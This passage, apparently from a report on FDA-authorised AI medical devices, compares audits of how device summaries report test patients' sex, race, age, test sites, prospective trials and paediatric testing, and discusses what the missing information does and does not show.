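| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | Information by sex | 16.1% |
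| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | Sex | 43.5% |
| Almarie and colleagues | 168, from 2024 | Race or ethnicity | 15.5% |
| Salih and colleagues | 1,105, 2021–2025 | Evidence on fairness | 11.8% |

The audits' figures for race are similar until 2023, while those for sex and for subgroup results vary more. Much of the variation comes from whether a team counted demographic reporting, subgroup results or a mixture of the two.

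A summary may give the age of a device's intended patients without giving the age of those in the test. Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, examined the indications for use, the official statement of what a device is for and whom it is meant for. Of 948 such statements on the list in November 2024, 383 (40 per cent) mentioned age, often only as "adult patients" or a similar phrase. That is well above the share of summaries in which other teams found the age of test patients, but it refers to the patients a device is meant for. A device for adults of any age may have been tested on nearly all over-60s.

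Teams also differ in how they treat repeat clearances. Most count every authorisation, but Chen, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diagnosis and Management of Alzheimer's Disease and Related Dementias*, counted only the first clearance of each product. They examined 24 dementia devices cleared between 2015 and December 2024, and found the age and sex distribution in fewer than half of the FDA summaries and the racial or ethnic distribution for at most one device. This rule stops a single company from dominating a small sample, but it leaves out any improvement in a product's later summaries.

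Abulibdeh, Lunde and colleagues looked beyond the summaries for clinical trials in a public registry and found them for only 34 of 1,357 devices. Nine of the 34 trials (26 per cent) reported some form of subgroup analysis, including five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity. Those nine trials cover under 1 per cent of the devices. The 26 per cent applies only to devices with registered trials, whose makers had already done more than most.

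The teams had to make judgements that other readers might not share. Lin and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion, and Salih and colleagues held weekly meetings to agree on unclear cases. Neither team reports how often two people gave the same answer when they read the same summary independently. The best available check is to compare Lin and colleagues' results with the scoping review's. The two covered almost the same devices, but one team found about a quarter more summaries with racial data than the other.

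### Has reporting improved?

The best evidence of a trend comes from comparisons in which one team applied the same rules to older and newer devices. Lin and colleagues found bias assessments in 11 of 437 older devices (2.5 per cent) and 49 of 254 newer ones (19.3 per cent). A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it is also unlikely to come from a change in definition, because the same people coded both groups from the same codebook.

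They say they divided the devices at 2021, when the FDA called for more transparency and closer monitoring of bias, but the sizes of the two groups do not fit that date. The FDA's current list has 346 decisions up to the end of 2020 and 475 up to the end of 2021. Older versions of the list were less complete, so the earlier group of 437 devices probably includes most of those from 2021. If so, the higher rate is for devices from 2022 and the first half of 2023, and the comparison cannot show whether reporting changed in 2021.

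Lin and colleagues found that the share of summaries that included safety assessment results fell from 36.8 to 13.4 per cent over the same period. The increase in subgroup results was therefore not simply due to longer or more detailed summaries.

Salih and colleagues also found that the share of their summaries with evidence on fairness rose from 12.8 per cent in 2021 to 33.5 per cent in 2025. These rates cover only the summaries the team kept, so the share of all summaries was lower in each year. Part of the rise could also come from makers using more of the terms the program searched for, such as "bias". The share with evidence on usability fell from 36.2 to 16.2 per cent, and newer summaries were no more likely than older ones to have evidence on at least three of the six principles. Makers appear to have added information about patient groups without becoming more open in general.

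The evidence that reporting on the make-up of test patients has improved comes from comparing audits by different teams. Almarie and colleagues compare their 15.5 per cent for race or ethnicity with the scoping review's 3.6 per cent and conclude that reporting has improved but remains inadequate. Differences in how the teams coded the summaries might explain the gap, but the results of the two teams that audited the 2023 list differed by only about a quarter, and the 2024 figure of 15.5 per cent is more than three times the higher of the two.

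A change in the mix of devices does not explain the increase either. Summaries for De Novo devices give race more often, and these devices made up 5.4 per cent of the 2024 cohort, against 2.9 per cent of the devices in Lin and colleagues' audit. But even among 510(k) devices, 13 per cent of the 2024 summaries gave race or ethnicity. Radiology's share was nearly the same in both groups, at 74 and 77 per cent. The rise in race reporting is therefore probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

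The evidence on sex is weaker, because no team counted it in the same way for older devices. The 43.5 per cent in 2024 is well above STAT's 8 per cent for 2012 to 2020, and about twice the 22.1 per cent of summaries in the scoping review that gave any demographic description. Reporting has clearly improved, but measuring the rate of improvement precisely would require one team to apply one codebook to every year.

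None of these studies tested why reporting increased. Possible reasons include the FDA's statements on transparency and bias, and growing attention to bias among researchers and buyers. None of the audits in the table counted the sex or race of test patients for devices authorised after about September 2024. The current list has roughly 580 such devices, more than a third of the total.

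## Does missing information mean that a device was not tested on a group?

No. An audit of public summaries can show that a maker published nothing about Black patients, for example, but not that its test set had none. The same information could be missing because the test left the group out, because nobody calculated a separate result for the group, or because the maker sent separate results to the FDA but left them out of the summary.

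A group is unlikely to be completely absent when a maker tests at several varied US hospitals. Lin and colleagues found a median of 300 patients among summaries that gave a sample size. If one patient in ten belongs to a group, a test of that size should include about 30 patients from the group. Only some of the 30 will have the disease, though, so the test may still reveal little about the group. A maker that tests in a single country may have no patients at all from some groups.

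### What the FDA says about its review

The main objection to the audits is that the researchers read only the summaries, while FDA reviewers read the full submission. Windecker and colleagues acknowledge that makers may have given the FDA information that never became public, and Almarie and colleagues say they may have undercounted what makers disclosed.

According to AuntMinnie, the FDA's web page listing AI devices stated in 2024 that the agency's review of each device included "an evaluation of appropriate study diversity", based on the device's intended use and technology. If so, the agency had considered the make-up of the test set even when the device's summary did not report it.

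The statement set no minimum for any group, and "diversity" could refer to scanners or hospitals as well as patients. Reviewers could also check who was in a test without asking for separate accuracy figures for each group.

The page no longer mentions diversity. By late July 2025 the FDA had changed the phrase to "an evaluation of study appropriateness", which was still there in February 2026. IntuitionLabs' guide, updated in October 2026, describes the page in similar terms.

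The change came as the FDA was removing such language more widely. In January 2025 it took down pages on diversity, gender and health equity, according to MedTech Dive. In April it reissued its guidance on sex-specific data in device studies without the diversity-related wording (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA reissues sex-specific data guidance after sanitizing anything considered DEI-related*). The timing suggests a connection with the list page but does not prove one. The new wording also does not show that reviewers stopped looking at who was in the tests.

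### Why the missing information still matters

A hospital choosing between two products has not seen the data, even if the FDA has. ACR DSI, the data science institute of the American College of Radiology, made this case in slides on the FDA's website. The slides list what buyers and users need to know, including the patients' racial and ethnic mix, where they came from and which scanners produced the images.

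Lin and colleagues accept that a summary may leave out some of what the FDA received, but argue that it should contain most of the data on safety and effectiveness. They also checked the instructions for use and found nothing relevant to their analysis, which weakens the idea that makers publish the information elsewhere.

Confidentiality also does little to explain why the information is missing. The percentage of women in a test set is neither raw data nor a trade secret, and some makers publish it.

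When a device's public summary doesn't mention a bias evaluation, an outsider cannot tell whether there was one. Lin and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that makers typically did not disclose results even when they had evaluated bias. Public documents can support that claim only when a maker mentions an evaluation but omits the result.

Authorisation does not establish whether a device was tested on a particular group. Walston, Takita and colleagues (2026) point out in *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* that authorisation shows a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups.

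### Why makers leave the information out

Some makers probably have demographic data but do not publish it. The consultancy Innolitics advises companies that if a study of doctors using the device has too few patients of some races or ethnicities, a study of the algorithm on its own can make up for this. Companies that follow this advice must know the race and ethnicity of the patients in their test sets.

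Other makers publish a conclusion without the supporting figures. According to Innolitics' digest of the clearance document for a lung-nodule program, the results did not depend on patients' age, sex or race. The digest gives one range of improvement, 0.12 to 0.30, for all subgroups together, so a reader cannot tell which group benefited least. Nobody outside the FDA can count how many makers hold unpublished results, because the submissions are confidential.

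Other makers may never have had the information, because the archive that supplied their images did not include it. One maker tested a chest X-ray program on three public collections, from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the National Institutes of Health, according to another digest by Innolitics. The digest describes the collections as representing the US population, though three institutions are probably too few for that.

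Missing records are a real problem among the 2024 devices. Of the 26 summaries with figures for race or ethnicity, at least eight include patients of unknown race. These patients made up 28 per cent of the total for MammoScreen, a breast cancer program, and 17.2 per cent for Sepsis ImmunoScore, which predicts sepsis. Another 51 summaries give the patients' sex but not their race. Some of the makers may have received only the patients' sex from the archive, while others may have had both and published only the sex.

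Anonymised images can still include data on patients' race. According to Innolitics, Annalise-AI tested an earlier version of its chest X-ray software on anonymised images from four US hospital networks. The company's 2025 summary, which reuses earlier test data, gives race for most patients. No audit has measured how often archives lack data on race.

A third group of makers did no clinical study, often because they could rely on a predicate device and laboratory tests. Windecker and colleagues published figures that allow a rough estimate of how much of the missing information this explains. They found no information by sex for 758 of 903 devices and none by age for 786.

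| What the public documents show | Devices with no information by sex | Devices with no information by age |
|---|---|---|
| A clinical study, but no such information | 360 (47.5%) | 388 (49.4%) |
| No clinical study | 218 (28.8%) | 218 (27.7%) |
| Unclear whether there was a study | 180 (23.7%) | 180 (22.9%) |

The absence of a study therefore accounts for between 29 and 53 per cent of the blanks on sex. In the remaining cases, the maker tested the device on patient data but the documents gave no information by sex. Windecker and colleagues did not count race, so the same calculation cannot be done for race.

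Demographic details may matter less for some device functions. Windecker and colleagues say that software that draws up work lists or links scans in a hospital's image archive, for example, may need no clinical study. A patient's race is unlikely to affect whether such software works. This is less true of software that positions patients in a scanner or removes noise from images, because body size can affect both tasks.

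Makers of devices that look for a disease or other condition report race or ethnicity more often than makers of other devices. The table published by Almarie and colleagues lists a sensitivity for 54 of the 168 devices from 2024, which is a rough sign that those devices look for a disease or other condition. Between 16 and 19 of the 54 (30 to 35 per cent) also have figures for race or ethnicity, compared with at most 10 of the other 114 (9 per cent). Some of the difference may come from some companies being more open about everything.

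A device's function does not explain most of the missing data on devices for which a difference between groups could mean a missed diagnosis. Of the 54 makers that published a sensitivity for such a device, at least 35 gave no figures for race or ethnicity.

### Missing details about how the software was built

Makers leave out much more than demographics. Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Black Box*, examined 510(k) summaries for radiology software cleared by October 2023. Of 298 products, they excluded 200 that manage or process images and studied the 98 that help doctors find, diagnose or prioritise disease. Sixty-seven of the 98 were triage programs.

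The people who label training images follow instructions, such as how to mark the edges of a bleed, and these instructions affect what the program learns. Youssef and colleagues looked for them in the summaries, on product web pages and in journal articles listed there. They found no instructions for any of the 98 devices, and only one maker gave access to its training data.

They also checked how each maker established the ground truth, the correct answers used to judge the program. They found no explanation for 56 devices. For another 27, the maker referred to experts without giving their qualifications. The remaining 15 used a firmer standard: biopsy in seven cases, an established clinical scale in five and measurements from a specific medical device in three.

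These results are the clearest evidence that missing information does not mean nothing was done. Somebody labelled the images for these programs, and a maker cannot calculate sensitivity without deciding which patients are ill. The labelling instructions and the ground truth must have existed in some form, even if informal or poor.

The same gaps also limit what readers can learn from demographic data. Suppose the experts who set the reference answers miss more cancers in dense breasts. A program that misses the same cancers will appear accurate for women with dense breasts, because the experts labelled those women healthy. Even a complete table of results by group would not show the error unless the maker also explained where the answers came from.

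The FDA has suggested a format that could help. Its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes a sample 510(k) summary with a model card, a short standard description of an AI system.

### Chains of predicates

Youssef and colleagues also traced each of the 98 devices through its predicates to the first device in its line. All 67 triage programs traced back to the Viz.ai stroke software that the FDA authorised through De Novo in 2018, and the six programs that only mark suspicious areas traced back to an older product, RapidScreen RS-2000. The researchers found no mismatch in function along these two lines.

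The other 25 devices help with diagnosis, and their lines of predicates are less consistent. They all go back to QuantX, which assesses breast lesions, or OsteoDetect, which finds fractures. The predicate for Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, was OsteoDetect. Eight more breast programs and one for prostate cancer followed from Transpara. The predicate for Critical Care, which looks for a collapsed lung, was the fracture detector BoneView, and the predicate for EchoGo Pro, which looks for coronary artery disease on heart ultrasound, was a breast ultrasound program.

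Youssef and colleagues conclude that such claims may meet the FDA's definition of substantial equivalence but are far from equivalent in diagnostic function. They found mismatches with the predicate in six of the eight programs that only diagnose and in four of the 17 or 18 that both detect and diagnose (the paper gives both totals).

These chains do not show that the later devices went untested. The FDA defined some of these device types broadly, and a device can be legally equivalent to one used on a different body part. A fracture detector's test results cannot show whether a program detects breast cancer, so Transpara's maker would have needed mammograms to show that its program worked. When a device's function differs this much from its predicate's, reliance on the predicate is a poor explanation for missing patient data.

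Almarie and colleagues found that 50 of the 141 different predicates behind the 2024 clearances were not on the FDA's AI list. A predicate with no algorithm has no record of how accurate an algorithm was for women or for Black patients, so nobody will have that evidence unless the new device's maker produces it.

### Is race the right thing to report?

Another objection to some of the demand for racial data is that scanners do not detect race. Body thickness, breast density and machine settings affect an X-ray, and skin tone affects a camera image of skin. Race is loosely related to some of these factors and unrelated to others. A category such as "Asian" covers people with very different bodies, and "Other" gives almost no information about a person's body.

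Comparing a device's accuracy by race can understate a problem that has another cause. Suppose, as an invented example, that a mammography program detects 95 per cent of cancers in women with less dense breasts and 80 per cent in women with dense breasts, whatever their race. If 30 per cent of the cancer patients in one racial group and 60 per cent in another have dense breasts, the program will detect 90.5 per cent of cancers in the first group and 86 per cent in the second. The gap between the racial groups is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 15 points between the density groups. The racial comparison would also need many more patients to distinguish the gap from chance, and it would not reveal the cause.

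The objection is a good reason to report more than race, but makers seldom report the alternatives. Lin and colleagues found that even fewer summaries gave results by body mass index or skin tone than by race. Scanner details are also scarce. If makers stopped reporting race now, most would have nothing better to replace it with.

Comparing results by race also reveals problems that physical measurements can miss. Walston and colleagues note that AI can identify a patient's demographic group from images even when it wasn't trained to, and may use the group as a shortcut instead of looking for signs of disease. A program that had learned to expect less disease in Black patients could perform worse for them at every body size and breast density, and only a comparison by race would show this.

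*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a 2026 review of 27 studies, reports that several studies found differences in accuracy between racial and ethnic groups, including lower sensitivity for minority patients in some settings. A difference by race does not show what caused it, but it gives the maker a starting point for checking whether body size, breast density or the scanner accounts for it.

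## How widely were the devices tested across hospitals, ages and populations?

Few makers publish how many hospitals supplied their test patients. Lin and colleagues found the number of sites in 127 of the 691 summaries they reviewed (18.4 per cent), and the median number was four. Makers gave a sample size more often, in 323 summaries (46.7 per cent). The median sample size was 300, and half of the samples fell between 135 and 700. The smallest had five participants and the largest 374,160.

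A test with the median number of patients and the median of four sites would average about 75 patients per site. Annalise-AI's chest X-ray test also used four sites, but it had more than ten times as many cases.

The abstract by Lin and colleagues calls the 300 a training sample size, which would tell us nothing about how the devices were tested. The body of the article treats it as the size of the study the maker reported, and an earlier audit supports that reading. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) summarises the audit, which the same team published in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. They read the FDA documents for 130 devices authorised between January 2015 and December 2020. They found a median of 300 for evaluation samples alone, and no sample size for 59 of the devices.

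Makers reported the number of evaluation sites for 41 of the 130 devices. Four were evaluated at one site, eight at two and the other 29 at more than two. This reporting rate is higher than the one Lin and colleagues found, possibly because the two teams looked at different kinds of device. The FDA's current list has 304 entries from 2016 to 2020 alone, so the 130 were a minority of the authorised devices.

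Wu and colleagues found that 17 of the 130 evaluations mentioned performance for groups such as men and women, but Lin and colleagues found only 11 such cases among their 437 older devices, which should include nearly all of the 130. Either the earlier team used a looser definition or the later one missed some cases. Seventeen cases would raise the rate for the older devices from 2.5 to 3.9 per cent, still far below the rate for newer ones.

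### Old images or new patients

A maker can test a device retrospectively, on images and records that hospitals already hold, or prospectively, by enrolling patients for the purpose. Lin and colleagues found which approach makers had used for 305 devices. Data collection was retrospective for 252 of them (82.6 per cent), prospective for 49, and both for four.

In *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology*, Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu (2025) made a similar count for radiology devices only. The table shows each team's count as a share of all the devices that team examined.

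| Audit | Devices | With prospective testing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 130, authorised 2015–2020 | 4 | 3.1% |
| Lin and colleagues | 691, to July 2023 | 53 | 7.7% |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | 717 in radiology, to June 2024 | 33 | 4.6% |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903, to August 2024 | 53 | 5.9% |

These shares are minimums, because many makers do not state how they collected their data. Among the makers that do, the prospective share is 17 per cent in Lin and colleagues' audit and 22 per cent in Windecker and colleagues'. The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of the range, since a company that paid to enrol patients has good reason to mention it. Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues report in *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* that fewer than 20 per cent of 1,016 devices cited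 prospective validation, which is compatible with all of these figures but too imprecise to help choose between them.

Randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients the device is used for, are rarer still. Lin and colleagues counted six among 691 devices (0.9 per cent). They report 1.6 per cent because they count only the 368 summaries that gave a study design. Windecker and colleagues found 12 among 903 devices (1.3 per cent).

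Besides being limited by gaps in hospital archives, retrospective tests measure the program on its own, whereas in a hospital a doctor reads its output. Wu and colleagues note that a prospective study might reveal, for example, that clinicians rely on a decision aid to make the primary diagnosis. Sivakumar and colleagues found that only 56 of the 717 radiology devices (8 per cent) were tested with a human operator.

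Estimates of how many devices had any clinical test differ widely. Sivakumar and colleagues found clinical testing for 208 of 717 radiology devices (29 per cent), while Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of 903 devices of all kinds (56 per cent). The two teams must have defined a clinical test differently, because the gap remains when only radiology devices are compared. At least 294 of the 692 radiology devices in Windecker and colleagues' sample (42 per cent) had a study, even if all 211 of the other devices did.

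*FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 8.6 per cent of devices had a formal clinical trial, 68.6 per cent had a retrospective analysis and 22.8 per cent had no clinical testing. Seven of the devices went through the "special" 510(k), a shorter review for changes to a maker's own products. Four of those seven had no clinical testing, compared with about a fifth of the 61 that went through the ordinary review.

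### What happens when a program moves to another hospital

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the number of hospitals matters. They trained three models to detect a collapsed lung, using a standard neural network design for reading chest X-rays and images from a different hospital for each model. The hospitals were the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center in Maryland, Stanford Health Care in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The researchers then tested each model on patients from all three.

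They measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The 2022 summary describes substantial drops at new hospitals. Wu, Wu and Zou (2021), in *Explaining medical AI performance disparities across sites with confounder Shapley value analysis*, give the full set of scores from a follow-up with the same three hospitals:

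| Model trained at | Tested at Beth Israel | Tested at Stanford | Tested at NIH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beth Israel | 0.895 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| Stanford | 0.865 | 0.897 | 0.852 |
| NIH | 0.737 | 0.749 | 0.884 |

Each of the three models performed best at the site where it was trained, and their scores there were almost equal. A buyer who saw only those results would have had no reason to prefer one model. At the other sites, the Stanford model's score fell by 0.03 to 0.05 and the NIH model's by 0.13 to 0.15.

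These were the researchers' own models, and no company sells them. A maker that trains on images from many hospitals should see smaller drops. The experiment is still directly relevant to one kind of evidence that companies submit, because the three X-ray collections are public and at least one maker of a chest X-ray program has used all three as its test set.

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *Regulating AI Adaptation*. They report a largest drop of 0.18 in the text, but their table shows the NIH model's score falling by 0.20, from 0.848 at NIH to 0.645 at Beth Israel. They also retrained each model on 5,000 images from the new hospital. This raised scores there by 0.075 on average, and the NIH model's score at Beth Israel rose to 0.883. But the retrained models' scores at their original hospitals fell by 0.176 on average.

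Adapting a program to one hospital can therefore make it perform worse at another, and earlier test results do not apply to the adapted version. The same study traced 416 AI devices through their successive authorisations up to July 2023. It found that 101 had been updated, but the public documents reported retraining on new data for only six.

### Two clot detectors at 17 facilities

Commercial devices can also do worse in use than in the maker's test. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) evaluated two Aidoc programs that look for blood clots in the lungs, using scans from the 17 facilities of one academic health system. The correct answers came from the radiologists' reports, which a language model sorted with 97 per cent accuracy.

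The first program reads scans that doctors order because they suspect a clot. In Aidoc's test for the FDA, which used 499 cases, its sensitivity was 94.9 per cent and its specificity 94.0 per cent. On 30,678 scans from the health system, its sensitivity was 86.8 per cent and its specificity 99.1 per cent. The second program looks for clots on scans ordered for other reasons. In Aidoc's test, its sensitivity was 89.7 per cent and its specificity 90.1 per cent. In the health system, it found 336 of 457 clots, a sensitivity of 73.5 per cent, and its specificity was 99.8 per cent.

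Sensitivity fell and specificity rose for both programs, as happens when a program needs a higher score before it raises an alert. Part of the drop in sensitivity may therefore reflect a different setting rather than a weaker program. Mansuri and colleagues also could not confirm that the health system ran the FDA-cleared version, and they warn against treating the two sets of figures as directly comparable. They excluded 9,812 scans that were of poor quality or had an uncertain result, so performance on all scans may have been different.

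The FDA summary for the first program gave no patient demographics and no results by type of clot. Mansuri and colleagues had 3,279 clots, enough to report both. Sensitivity was 88.5 per cent for White patients, 85.9 per cent for Black patients and 83.6 per cent for Hispanic patients. The confidence interval for Hispanic patients ran from 76.3 to 89.3 per cent, which includes the figure for White patients. Sensitivity for women and men was within a percentage point.

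Sensitivity varied far more with the type of clot. The program found 99.3 per cent of the large clots that straddle the main artery to the lungs and 72.9 per cent of those in the smallest branches the study recorded. It found 89.7 per cent of recent clots and 65.3 per cent of older ones. The program would therefore be less sensitive in a group of patients with more small or old clots, for that reason alone. Mansuri and colleagues report that clot findings varied with race, age and sex.

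One of the largest gaps appeared only when results were broken down by age and care setting together. Among patients aged 40 to 65, sensitivity was 86.3 per cent in emergency departments and 77.1 per cent in outpatient clinics, although the margin of error for the clinics was almost 20 points wide.

### What a test at several hospitals can show about patient groups

A test at an outside hospital can reveal a gap between groups that a test at the training hospital understates. In the collapsed-lung experiment, Wu and colleagues compared the three models on the same Beth Israel patients. The AUC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the hospital's own model, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. The largest gap is more than four times the smallest, though the team gives no margins of error. A company that checks for racial gaps only at the hospitals that supplied its training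 images may underestimate the gaps at other hospitals.

Testing a device at more hospitals does not show how well it works for different groups unless the maker also splits the results by group. Suppose a device detects 80 per cent of cases in Black patients and 95 per cent in everyone else, and Black patients make up a fifth of the cases at each of four hospitals. Each hospital would report a sensitivity of 92 per cent, and a reader could easily take this agreement as a sign that the device works equally well for everyone.

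Patient demographics are only one possible reason that results differ between hospitals. The 2022 summary attributes the drops in the collapsed-lung experiment to demographic differences between the hospitals, and the follow-up study partly tested that explanation. Wu and colleagues resampled the outside hospital's patients to match those at the home hospital on age, sex, X-ray angle, image shape and other medical conditions, and measured how much of the accuracy gap each factor closed. They added the factors in different orders and averaged the effect of each, a method from game theory known as the Shapley value.

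Age and sex explained almost none of the drop in performance. Across six comparisons with drops of 0.032 to 0.147, age accounted for at most 0.001 and sex for at most 0.005. The angle of the X-ray accounted for up to 0.053 and other conditions for up to 0.028. Together, all the factors explained 27 per cent of the drop on average. The researchers could not include race because it was not recorded in all the hospitals' data. Race, scanner settings or differences in how each hospital labelled its images may account for some of the rest.

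The number of hospitals can also give a false impression of variety. Wu and colleagues note that outside hospitals often have similar locations, equipment and imaging methods. When they do, a good result across all of them is weak evidence of how a device would perform at a different kind of hospital. The 17 facilities in the clot study all belong to one health system, and four hospitals in different regions might well cover a wider range of patients.

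Small samples also limit what the tests can show. A group that makes up a tenth of patients would contribute about 30 people to a typical test. Split evenly across four hospitals, that is seven or eight at each, too few to tell a difference between hospitals from a difference between groups.

### Registered trials

Prospective trials could fill some of these gaps, because the researchers decide in advance whom to enrol and what to record. In August 2026 Lunde's team published a census of such trials in *PLOS Digital Health*. They collected the registration numbers in the FDA's summaries, looked up each trial on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov and searched for publications. Of the 1,357 devices they counted, 34 (2.5 per cent) had a linked trial. Twelve had posted results on the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication.

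| Specialty | Devices with a registered trial | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 3 of 1,059 | 0.3% |
| Cardiovascular | 12 of 126 | 9.5% |
| Neurology | 6 of 62 | 9.7% |
| Anaesthesiology | 0 of 22 | 0% |
| Other | 13 of 88 | 14.8% |

Only three of the 34 trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Another 28 measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar stand-in, and the other three measured effects on workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials.

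Most of the trials were small. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, 16 had between 100 and 500, and nine had more than 500. Twenty-three took place only in the United States, ten took place in more than one country, and the location of one is unknown. Three reported results by race or ethnicity, and none reported them by language.

Many trials also excluded patients on whom hospitals may use the devices. Almost all excluded children. Five of the 12 cardiovascular trials (42 per cent) and one of the three radiology trials excluded pregnant women. Some trials, especially in neurology, excluded people who did not speak English or who had a mental impairment. There can be good reasons for this, since participants must understand what they are consenting to, and exposing pregnant women to X-rays for research is hard to justify. But these trials provide no evidence about the groups they excluded.

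The census describes all 34 trials as prospective, but one of its tables classes four as retrospective, which would leave 30 prospective trials. It also includes only trials whose registration numbers the FDA has published with the device, so it misses any that a maker did not cite or that began after authorisation. Zapotoczny and colleagues found registration numbers for 27 of the 952 entries (2.8 per cent) on the November 2024 list. The similar results confirm that makers seldom cite a trial, but do not establish how many trials exist.

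### Children

In *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024) checked whether devices marketed for children had been tested on children. They covered 876 devices authorised up to March 2024 and counted anyone under 18 as a child. Two investigators read every document independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

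Labels for 149 devices (17.0 per cent) explicitly included children. Another 292 devices were labelled for adults only, and the labels for 435 did not say whether children were included. Of the 149 devices labelled as including children, 28 (18.8 per cent) were tested on data that included children and 22 (14.8 per cent) on data from adults only. For the remaining 99 (66.4 per cent), Brewster and colleagues could not tell whether the test data included children.

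Of the 50 devices whose test patients' ages were clear enough to judge, 44 per cent were labelled for use in children but tested only on adults. The share may be different among the other 99, whose makers published less. Brewster and colleagues recorded only whether a test set included any children, so even one with a single 17-year-old would have counted.

Test patients' ages were rarely reported for any kind of device. Brewster and colleagues found some information on age for 242 of the 876 devices (27.6 per cent). That is about twice the rate in Windecker and colleagues' audit, probably because that audit left out summaries that gave only an average age or a range.

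Zapotoczny and colleagues count far fewer devices for children, 42 of 952 (4.4 per cent), because they include only those with a stated age range that includes ages under 18. They put another 102 devices, labelled for "all ages" or in similar general terms, in a separate category. Together, the two categories contain 144 devices, close to the 149 that Brewster and colleagues found on a slightly shorter list.

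Six of the 42 devices with a specific age range had a registered trial, compared with none of the 102 with a general label. Of those 102, 93 were in radiology, and Zapotoczny and colleagues found that they mostly resembled the devices whose labels do not mention age. A general label may often describe who can be scanned rather than whom the maker studied.

Only five products were exclusively for children, and the first reached the market in 2020. Zapotoczny and colleagues suggest a shortage of data is part of the reason. Doctors avoid X-raying children when they can because of the radiation, so developers have fewer images for training and testing. Seven companies had extended an existing device's label to cover younger patients.

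The FDA counts everyone under 22 as a paediatric patient when it regulates devices, which complicates the count further. This is why the intended use of Annalise-AI's software starts at 22. Zapotoczny and colleagues found 116 devices with a stated age range that included someone under 22, but 74 of them were for people aged 18 and over. A maker could test such a device on 20-year-olds and truthfully report that it had included paediatric patients.

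## Do journal articles, or regulators in other countries, fill the gap?

Journal articles and foreign regulators' documents fill only part of the gap. Articles often give the sex of the patients on whom researchers tested a device, but they report race or ethnicity no more often than recent FDA summaries do. The official documents that researchers have examined in Japan and Europe contain even less demographic information. An article may also cover different patients from those in the maker's own test, in which case it can show how a device performs for a group, but not who was in the test that the FDA reviewed.

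### Articles on commercial radiology products

Walston and colleagues looked for every peer-reviewed test of a commercial radiology AI product published between January 2010 and November 2024. They searched PubMed, an index of medical journals, and the Health AI Register, an independent database of products allowed on the European market. They found 545 studies of 252 products from 142 companies.

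A study counted as reporting demographics if it gave patient numbers for at least two groups by sex, age or race, so an average age alone did not qualify. For sex, the team left out 92 studies of organs such as the breast or prostate, where nearly all patients are of one sex.

| Characteristic | Studies that gave patient numbers by group | Studies that also gave results for those groups |
|---|---|---|
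| Sex | 366 of 453 (81%) | 59 (13%) |
| Age | 79 of 545 (14%) | 40 (7%) |
| Race or ethnicity | 45 of 545 (8%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Any of the three | 392 of 545 (72%) | 77 (14%) |

Of the 392 studies with some demographic information, 366 counted men and women, but 307 of those did not report accuracy for each sex. Missing records are a poor explanation, because researchers who can count the men and women in a test can usually split the results by sex too.

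Journal articles report patients' sex more often than FDA summaries do; Almarie and colleagues found it in 43.5 per cent of the 2024 summaries. Articles report race or ethnicity less often, at 8 per cent compared with 15.5 per cent for summaries. The comparison is rough, since the articles go back to 2010 and some come from countries where hospitals may not record race. Twelve of the 45 studies that gave race or ethnicity also acknowledged that most of their patients belonged to one group.

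The subgroup results are concentrated in a minority of products. The 77 studies with matching patient numbers and results cover 52 products, a fifth of the total. One chest X-ray program, Lunit Insight CXR, had 34 studies, 16 of which gave results for at least one patient group. Only nine products had ten or more studies, and 135 (54 per cent) had just one, with no second study to check its findings against.

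Subgroup reporting also varied by type of scan. About 30 per cent of X-ray studies gave subgroup results, compared with 10 per cent of CT studies and 8 per cent of MRI studies. CT studies made up the largest share of the research, at 39 per cent. None of the 16 prostate studies split its patients by age or race.

The review leaves out products that have no published article, which makes demographic reporting look better than it is. Lin and colleagues found no associated peer-reviewed article for 60.6 per cent of the FDA-cleared devices they examined.

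### Newer studies and company money

Walston and colleagues tested whether more recent studies were more likely to report subgroup results, and found no clear trend. The odds ratio for each later year of publication was 1.039 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.959 to 1.127). The interval includes 1, which would mean no change.

Walston and colleagues go too far when they write that subgroup reporting has not become more common. The result does not show that nothing changed. Compounded over ten years, the interval runs from a fall of about a third in the odds of subgroup reporting to a more than threefold rise.

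The odds that a study gave any demographic numbers did rise, by 6.5 per cent a year (p = 0.030), which would nearly double them in a decade. The clearest rise was for age, at 13.2 per cent a year. For race or ethnicity, the odds fell by an estimated 6.1 per cent a year, but this could easily be chance. The article's discussion section omits the overall rise and reports no link between time and demographic reporting.

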